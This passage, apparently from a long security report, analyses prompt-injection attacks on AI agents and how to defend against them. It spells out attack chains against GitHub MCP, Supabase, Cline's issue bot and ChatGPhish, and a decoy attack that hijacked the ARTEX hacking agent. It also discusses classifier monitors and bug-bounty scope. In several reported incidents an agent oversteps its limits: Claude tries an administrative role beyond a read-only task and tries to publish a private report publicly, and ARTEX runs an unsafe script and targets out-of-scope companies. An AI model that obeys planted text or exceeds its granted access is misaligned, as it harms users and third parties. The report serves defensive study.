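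A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub already lets users create an access token for a single repository. The user could therefore have prevented the leak, but would have had to change the access whenever the work moved to another project. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid for agents.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a partial safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. It could have caught a leaked access key, but not a salary or a travel plan, because neither looks like a credential.

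### A database role above the rules

Supabase provides databases for apps. Its customers can use row-level security, rules that set which rows of a table each user may see. An online shopper, for example, might see only their own support tickets. One database role, intended for trusted software, is exempt from these rules.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the security company General Analysis in which a developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One of the tickets contained instructions from an attacker. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the instructions told the agent to fetch private data and write it into a field that the attacker could read.

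Pomerium, which sells access-control software, compares the permissions involved. The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. The support worker could read and answer tickets but could not open the sensitive tables. The agent could run any query on any table, although its task of listing tickets required less access than the support worker had.

Supabase said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer data leak through its MCP server. It also denied that the server bypasses row-level security, saying that the database still enforces the rules. But it acknowledged that the server may operate with higher privileges, as it did here, and in that case row-level security would not have protected the people whose data was in the tables.

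Supabase first tried to make the model more careful. It wrapped query results in warnings against following any instructions in them, tested the warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Developers can also limit the agent to one project, disable groups of tools or switch on read-only mode, which Supabase recommends but does not turn on by default. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket, but not from reading it.

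Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data (the live data of real users), and to use a test database or an anonymised copy instead. But it observes that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. These developers are therefore less likely to follow the advice, although they are more exposed to the attack.

### An issue bot in Cline's build system

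Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a Claude-based agent to their GitHub repository to answer new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands on the machine that handled the job.

The maintainers had restricted what the agent could do on GitHub itself, where it could read the code and write to issues. But Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that its job shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. As Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out, an attacker could use the cache to get from one job to the other:

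1. Instructions in an issue title made the agent run the attacker's program.
2. The program replaced files in the shared cache.
3. The nightly job loaded those files and ran the attacker's code, which could then steal the tokens used for publishing.
4. Those tokens could also publish the regular versions of Cline.

The last step depended partly on the services that distribute Cline. Two stores for code-editor extensions issued tokens that covered all of a publisher's extensions, so Cline could not limit a token to the nightly version without setting up a separate publisher. Cline also published nightly and regular releases of its command-line tool under the same package on npm, a registry of JavaScript software.

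Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude complied every time. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and went public on 9 February, after several attempts to get a response. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, somebody used the still-active token to publish an altered version of the command-line tool, which also installed the personal agent OpenClaw. Cline replaced this version after about eight hours.

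The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered package, according to The Hacker News (2026). The harm appears to have been small. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the official advisory, rates the severity low. A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News that OpenClaw is not malicious and that the altered package did not start OpenClaw's background service. Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. However, Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, notes in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that a more hostile attacker could have sent harmful code to every developer whose editor updates Cline automatically.

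The thief probably got in through the bot, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft to a bug hunter who had come across Khan's demonstration before he announced it.

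Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with a system that accepts releases only from a specific GitHub job. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* argues that this second change alone would have prevented the attack. That change would have made the stolen token useless on 17 February if Cline had also disabled publishing by token. But an attacker whose code was running inside the nightly job might still have been able to alter that night's release.

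### Why unused access matters more for an agent

People and conventional programs often have more access than they use. If someone submitted a support ticket requesting a copy of the customer table, a support worker who could open the table would normally ignore the request, and a program that lists tickets would only display it. Either could be attacked in other ways, but the text of an ordinary ticket would rarely cause either one to leak data through access it doesn't use.

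A stranger's text can lead an agent to use permissions its task doesn't require. Anyone who gives an agent a credential therefore has to consider everything the credential permits, as well as what the current task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with web browsers, which keep loading new code but restrict what it can do. Agents also pick up new instructions while they work, but the source of those instructions is hard to establish, and the restrictions on them are often missing or unreliable.

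Users may not know how much access they have granted. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. Such a server usually has the same access to files as the user, so approving a tool with a narrow description does not limit which files it can open. In one of Anthropic's servers, a tool for recording changes to a project could include a file from outside the project, and a second tool would then display that file's contents.

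Huang and colleagues flagged 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) because they could access files although their main purpose was something else. This is only a rough warning sign, since a server that stores an agent's memories has good reason to write files. They also confirmed 150 specific vulnerabilities by running each attack with and without a sandbox that allowed access only to the files the tool appeared to need. A vulnerability counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack and still let an ordinary request succeed. The 150 cases therefore don't show how often sandboxes work, but they do show that many tools can perform at least a basic task with much less access than they usually get.

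### The lethal trifecta

No agent should be granted all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Applying this rule doesn't require estimating how often the model resists an attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, directs it mainly at people who connect tools themselves. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product, but it can't foresee which other tools a user will add. A single tool can also supply all three parts, as GitHub's MCP server did.

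The Supabase case also fits the rule. The agent leaked the data by writing it to a ticket the attacker could read, so it did not have to contact an outside server.

In all three cases, the agent's task was to read reports from strangers, so it could not have done the task if their text had been blocked. The table shows what the user would have lost by removing one of the agent's other powers instead.

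| Case | Restriction | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Access to one public repository | Tasks that draw on several projects |
| GitHub | Permission to read but not to post | Code changes and replies made by the agent |
| Supabase | A test database with invented data | Help with real customers' tickets |
| Supabase | Read-only mode | Database changes made by the agent |
| Cline | No running of commands or writing of files | Possibly, testing whether a reported bug is real |

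For GitHub and Supabase, these losses are substantial in general but small for the requests in the demonstrations, because looking at a public repository's issues does not require access to private code, and listing tickets does not require permission to change them.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a similar choice with Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at elevated risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison welcomed it but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

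The trifecta is less helpful in the Cline case. Cline's source code is public, so the issue bot had little to steal. The only secret it could reach directly was the key the project used to pay for Claude. That key arguably completed the trifecta, but protecting it would not have protected the releases. The trifecta covers only data theft, and the greater danger was that an attacker could change what Cline sent to its users.

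### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

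An agent that needs all three must have a person approve its actions or pass some other reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for covering the changes an agent makes as well as the data it leaks.

Meta gives several examples of how to comply. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it has to ask before making a booking. A research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, but it runs in a browser with no saved logins. A programming agent with access to internal systems may work unsupervised if it reads only material from trusted authors.

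The properties can also change during a session. An agent might research a question on the web and then gain access to private files, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate at that point. In the GitHub case, the agent could have read the public issues first and then read the private code with posting switched off, but the user would have had to post any reply.

The GitHub and Supabase agents had all three properties, so the rule would have required supervision. But Claude Desktop, the app in Invariant Labs' demonstration, asked the user to approve each tool call by default, so the setup may have complied with the rule until the user chose to allow every call. Supabase also recommends manual approval but warns that users will tire of it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably harmless.

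The rule would have caught the Cline problem only if the person applying it knew about the shared cache. The bot read strangers' text and could change things, so it had two of the three properties. The third is access to a sensitive system. The bot's GitHub permissions showed no such access, so a reviewer who didn't know about the cache could have approved it.

Willison later added an objection to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to make changes "safe", but he argued that this combination can do harm even without access to anything private. The Cline bot, for example, could do harm because a more powerful job trusted files that the bot could change. Meta does say that its rule supplements least privilege rather than replaces it.

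### Who sets the limits

Least privilege would have been easy to apply to Cline's bot. Its job was always the same, so the maintainers could have set its permissions once. Khan and Snyk both say that a bot for sorting issues does not need to run commands or write files. If Cline's bot had been unable to run commands, it could not have started the chain Khan described.

Matching permissions to the task is harder when a developer's requests change from hour to hour, because someone has to keep adjusting the permissions. Many people avoid this work by granting far more access than they need. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched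 off.

People may be better at setting limits before the work begins. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many may have rejected plans because they disliked the technical approach, so the difference isn't clear evidence of better security decisions. But it does suggest that people read plans more carefully, which is a reason to ask them once, at the start, which repositories or tables a task may involve.

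Vendors also influence the decision through their default settings and how finely they let customers divide access. Supabase could make read-only mode the default, and a token covering only one product would have limited the damage to Cline's releases.

The person who grants access may not be the one harmed if it is misused. The GitHub user risked their own secrets, but the Supabase developer risked their customers'. Cline's maintainers exposed the computers of millions of people who had no say in how the issue bot was set up.

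### Whether a stronger model would make wide access acceptable

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful in everyday work, while attacks are occasional. If a model almost never obeyed a planted instruction, many users could reasonably prefer wide access. The agent in the GitHub demonstration ran on Claude 4 Opus, and the Cline bot ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since replaced both models several times. In tests Anthropic published in August 2026, no attack succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

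Auto mode also addresses the GitHub case more directly. Before the agent publishes code or opens a pull request, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and the classifier is designed to flag private code that is about to be made public. An agent could then keep access to every repository without being able to move data freely between them. This restricts the user less than a rule of one repository per session, but it relies on a learned classifier to recognise what is private.

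The Cline case shows the risk of relying on a low average rate of successful attacks. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's public contest, but it complied in all of Khan's tests. One possible reason is that Cline inserted the issue title into the agent's own instructions, so the model was less likely to treat it as text from an outsider. Even a good model can't fully compensate when an operator presents outside text this way.

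Willison also warns that a project's instructions may tell an agent to install a package that turns out to be malicious. Installing packages is a normal part of programming, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. Khan's attack similarly ran harmful code during an installation, and Claude had no chance to inspect it. Restricting what the installed program can access would limit the damage even if neither the model nor the classifier detected anything wrong.

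The classifier also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks designed to find its failures. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions against expecting the same rate in ordinary use, where such attacks are much rarer.

Wide access can be dangerous even without an attacker. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The classifier stopped both actions, which supports Anthropic's case for auto mode. But the first action would have failed even without the classifier if the account had lacked permission to assign administrative roles.

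Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he wants more independent evidence that it withstands prompt injection. For now, he is looking for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

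## Where red teams look

A test of how well Claude resists planted instructions could not have uncovered ShadowPrompt, because the attacker's instruction appeared to come from the user. Finding the chain required examining the browser extension, old CAPTCHA software on a subdomain, and how the two interacted, and few testers examine all three.

### Testing the model

A red team that tests a model usually keeps the model's environment fixed and varies the hostile text. Gray Swan's contests and most of OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follow this pattern. This produces an attack success rate, which developers can use to compare models or track one model family over time.

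Such tests often use simulated tools, like AgentDojo's mail and banking tools. A simulated tool has no command injection flaw unless somebody builds one in, so a test can record a tool call as harmless when the real tool would have run an attacker's program. A test can also count an attack as successful when a real bank would have refused the payment.

Tests that judge only the model's reply miss even more. In the TicketOracle experiment, the researchers learned only from the server's log that 24 of the 70 attempts at a blind change had gone through.

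### Testing the whole product

Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, from January 2025, is an early account of testing entire applications. It advises testers to start from what a system can do and where people use it, and observes that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. In one case study that hardly involves the model, an application that used AI to process video relied on an outdated component with a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw. Microsoft's 2026 accounts of Semantic Kernel and AutoJack go further, tracing an attack through the software around the model to the code that carried it out.

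Testing a whole product can reveal that some routes to the assistant are less protected than others. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes how the company Rein Security examined a large retailer's shopping assistant in March 2026, on its own initiative and through the public mobile app. The assistant's chat box had a filter that kept conversations to shopping, but the app's search field led to the same assistant with weaker filtering. Rein says it then extracted details of the assistant's instructions and tools, and finally ran code in the system behind it.

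Rein blames a common arrangement in which a gateway inspects a model's inputs and outputs but not the tool calls in between. The general argument is sound, but the evidence for this case is hard to assess because Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so nobody else can check the chain. According to Rein, the retailer had still not fixed the flaws on 16 July, four months after the report.

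This kind of work uncovers one attack chain at a time and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The results also depend heavily on what the testers think to try.

### Who found the chains

Outsiders found ShadowPrompt, BodySnatcher, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the flaw in Cline's issue bot. Microsoft's own researchers found the flaws in Semantic Kernel and AutoGen Studio. Companies seldom announce flaws they fixed before release, so the public record consists mostly of flaws their internal teams missed and is poor evidence of how well those teams work.

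Outside researchers can ignore how a company divides its work. Varonis, for example, could follow stolen text from Copilot to Bing without asking which department ran either. But outsiders also work under limits. The bounty policy Anthropic published on 7 May 2026 tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and to stay out of other people's accounts and data. Such conditions are reasonable, but they often mean researchers must infer the last step of a chain, as Varonis did when it estimated what else SearchLeak could have stolen.

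Many of these outsiders also sell security products, which gives them a reason to publish findings and to make them sound as bad as possible.

### Scanners and automated attackers

A code scanner can cover thousands of MCP servers, but it can detect little about where a server runs or who can reach it. The last step of SearchLeak would also have been hard to detect with a scanner, because fetching a picture from an address is a normal function of Bing's image search.

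AI agents now carry out penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a live system, normally with its owner's permission. One example is CodeWall's agent, which found the flaw in McKinsey's assistant. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has compared attacks on live targets by people guiding an AI with attacks by agents working alone. Both approaches reduced but did not eliminate the expertise an attack required. The agents working alone often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while attacks guided by a person could be quieter.

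AI has also made it much easier to write bug reports, including wrong ones. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some of which described bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In July, GitHub divided its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). According to Markovic (2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*), invalid submissions had overwhelmed Google's reviewers by October, and Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty. Keverenge describes the stop as temporary.

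Anthropic's policy requires a working demonstration with every submission and allows the company to close theoretical reports from scanners or AI. This favours researchers who have already assembled a chain, which they can submit as the demonstration, over those who have found a single link. For example, a report on ShadowPrompt's wide allowlist alone, without the XSS flaw, could have looked theoretical.

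Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI has raised its maximum reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and plans a security sprint with outside researchers.

### Flaws that belong to two teams

Bounty programmes commonly sort reports by whether the model or the application is at fault. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty for generative AI, puts a report under application flaws if an attacker can use prompt injection to read, write or run something through an application, and under models if only the model's output changes.

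A single flaw is fairly easy to class as either a model safety issue or a security bug, but an attack can chain both kinds together. In Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI treated the planted memories as a model safety issue, while the image flaw was an ordinary security bug. A reviewer who looked at only one of the two would have underestimated the leak.

Severity scores for single flaws encourage the same mistake. Bounties can partly correct this by giving outsiders a reason to find out what a flaw leads to. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, pays $1,000 for a high-quality report of a moderate-severity XSS flaw and $8,000 for a critical one. A web team inside the company may simply fix the flaw without learning that the agent would have obeyed instructions delivered through the next one.

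### What the bounty programmes cover

The four largest bounty programmes for AI products divide the work differently. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March, separate from its existing security bounty. Google started a bounty for AI products in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

| Programme | How it sorts reports | What happens to a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure are in scope; the model's content and responses are not | One report may cover several flaws if the chain is needed to show the impact |
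| OpenAI, security and safety bounties | By whether the problem meets the criteria for a security vulnerability | Staff may move a report from one programme to the other |
| Google, AI bounty | By security or abuse, and by the importance of the product | One panel considers both reward tables and pays the highest amount possible |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | By type of flaw, severity and quality of the report | The report earns the single highest award for which it qualifies |

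On paper, Google's reward program is the best suited to attacks that chain software flaws with model weaknesses, because researchers don't have to decide which of the two matters. Its top reward at launch was $20,000, for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product. The maximum for stealing sensitive data was $15,000.

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps out flukes, and it may not exclude many attacks, since successful ones often worked again when Dziemian and colleagues reran them. But attackers can keep trying with an unreliable attack. If it works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 20 emails has an 88% chance of at least one success. OpenAI may still consider reports of attacks below the threshold case by case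 if they show a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy.

Anthropic's security policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives researchers a separate email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an earlier, invitation-only scheme for jailbreaks. The security policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but Anthropic has accepted reports, including ShadowPrompt, in which injected instructions reached Claude through a software flaw.

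Some of the exclusions cover steps in an attack chain. When users let Claude Code edit files without asking, it can change a file that another program on the machine later runs. Anthropic holds the user responsible for that and does not count it as a vulnerability. Microsoft has a similar exclusion for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The framework trusts the store where an agent's progress is saved, so if an attacker writes to that store, Microsoft considers the deployment at fault, not the framework.

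Both rules are defensible, because a vendor can't secure every program on a customer's computer or every customer's storage. But attackers want to reach trusted storage, such as Cline's shared cache. A researcher who finds a way in may learn that, under each vendor's rules, the decisive step is someone else's responsibility.

Flaws in a third party's code raise the same difficulty. Under its policy, Anthropic may, at its discretion, pay $100 for a flaw that a third party fixes with Anthropic coordinating. By contrast, Microsoft (2025) announced in December 2025 that any critical vulnerability that directly and demonstrably affected its online services would qualify for a reward, whether the code belonged to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project.

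That promise matters because Microsoft's narrower programmes have gaps. The dedicated bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that SearchLeak affected, was open only to participants in a hacking event, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. It paid nothing for flaws of moderate severity and excluded agents that users had built insecurely themselves. The consumer programme refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. It also excludes, sensibly, prompt injections that affect only the attacker, as well as some flaws for which Microsoft is already investigating a broad fix.

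Anthropic has an exclusion similar to the last one. In May, it was working on a general fix for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's permission requests, and it warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This keeps the company from paying repeatedly for one underlying problem, but researchers can't easily tell whether a report was a duplicate or was dismissed without good reason. Anthropic closed Manifold's report on forged clicks on similar grounds.

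### ChatGPhish

A dispute in the spring of 2026 shows how these rules work on a report that fits no category well. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, which the security company published on 29 May, concerns what happens when someone asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page. The chain has three parts:

1. The page contains text that steers the model, which writes a genuine summary and then adds a false account alert.
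2. ChatGPT's website turns the link in the alert into a live one and automatically loads any image that comes with it.
3. Nothing on the screen tells the user that the alert came from the page and not from ChatGPT.

A user might follow the link to a fake login page. The image could also be a QR code, which moves the victim to a phone and away from the protections on a work computer. When the image loads, the attacker's server receives the user's IP address, browser type and the time. Permiso used Firefox's summary feature for its tests but says the browser is not at fault. The company wants AI products to separate web content clearly from the assistant's own words.

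Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April through Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug bounty. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem because the report lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May. The reviewers first marked it "not applicable" and later called it a duplicate of an earlier report. On 7 May Permiso asked to discuss the wider impact, and it published its findings three weeks later. Permiso's timeline lists no fix and is the only source for OpenAI's side of the exchange.

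The two later replies are compatible, because a report can duplicate an earlier one that OpenAI never accepted as a vulnerability. Permiso may also have hurt its case at the start. It claimed XSS in the title of its first report, but the published demonstrations show links and images, with no script running in the page. It dropped the claim from the second title.

The remaining weakness is real but moderate. Permiso did not show that an attacker could read a conversation or take over an account without the user's help, but a false alert in a summary could still lead a user to type a password into a fake page. OpenAI's check on full web addresses may offer little protection here, because a fixed image on a public page carries none of the user's data. The false alert is also not a conventional software bug, nor is it clearly one of the "harmful actions" in the safety bounty.

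The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in AI agents but did not publicise the flaws. This silence may do users little harm when a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers. It does more harm when users have to install an update themselves, or when another developer has made the same mistake.

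### One CVE number in eight incidents

CVE numbers are a poor measure of how often agents fail. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) published a round-up of AI security incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026. Claw Times, an anonymous news site, lists eight incidents from it, and only one is listed with a CVE number. Attackers were already exploiting that one, a flaw in Flowise, a program for building agents. OWASP's summary contains no such count, and OWASP doesn't intend the round-up to be exhaustive, so the "one in eight" figure comes from a selected list.

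The tally also mixes different kinds of incidents. In one, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. In another, an OpenClaw agent deleted the contents of its user's inbox. It isn't obvious what product flaw a CVE entry would record in either case.

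The more telling entry is GrafanaGhost, in which planted instructions let attackers extract data through an AI feature of Grafana, a monitoring product. It closely resembles EchoLeak, which Microsoft published as a CVE, but Claw Times lists no number for it. A search of the CVE lists for this type of chain could therefore find EchoLeak and miss GrafanaGhost. However, Claw Times also names three numbered flaws in agent software that became public in the days after the round-up.

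### ARTEX

An AI agent that attacks other systems reads what those systems send back, including text and files from people who have reason to mislead it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports an FBI warning that criminals had used one such agent, the autonomous penetration-testing tool ARTEX, against banks, governments, hospitals and others since at least August. In one series of break-ins at financial companies in South Korea, the attackers stole the personal details of roughly 67,000 people.

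In late November, two security companies separately showed in laboratory tests that a target could make ARTEX run the target's code. One of them, NebuSec, built decoy services and pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. Across two AI models and six decoys, the planted code ran in 33 of 36 attempts, once within 27 seconds. NebuSec later added a seventh decoy, which succeeded in all eight runs.

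NebuSec also planted eight direct prompt injections, and the agent downloaded seven but obeyed none. The decoys worked because hostile code ran as a side effect of a routine step, such as copying a repository or loading a backup. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does little against this kind of attack, and would have done little against AutoJack.

Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, did have to persuade the model. Its bait led the agent to a script, which the agent at first refused to run because it correctly judged it unsafe. The agent ran the script after a series of misleading errors made doing so look like ordinary troubleshooting. Baldur documented a single run with one model, GLM-5.3, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. NebuSec's 92% isn't an estimate for real attacks either, since the company chose the scenarios.

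In both cases, the damage came from the operator's setup, which ran the code in the same container as the operator's passwords and keys. An intruder would have gained much less if the code had run in a separate container without those credentials. Neither company showed a way to escape the container and reach the host machine.

*ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026), Baldur's account of its test, describes a second problem that also affects people who do this work legally. A client's old domain record may now point to another company's server, and an autonomous tester that follows the record attacks a company that never agreed to a test. During Baldur's trial, ARTEX repeatedly considered companies that only resembled its target, and a misleading record led it to start building tools to scan itself. A third group, Café Security Research, read ARTEX's source code and found a likely reason.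 The program checked the limits of an assignment only against its own records, not against the commands its agents ran, and it skipped the approval step for every agent.
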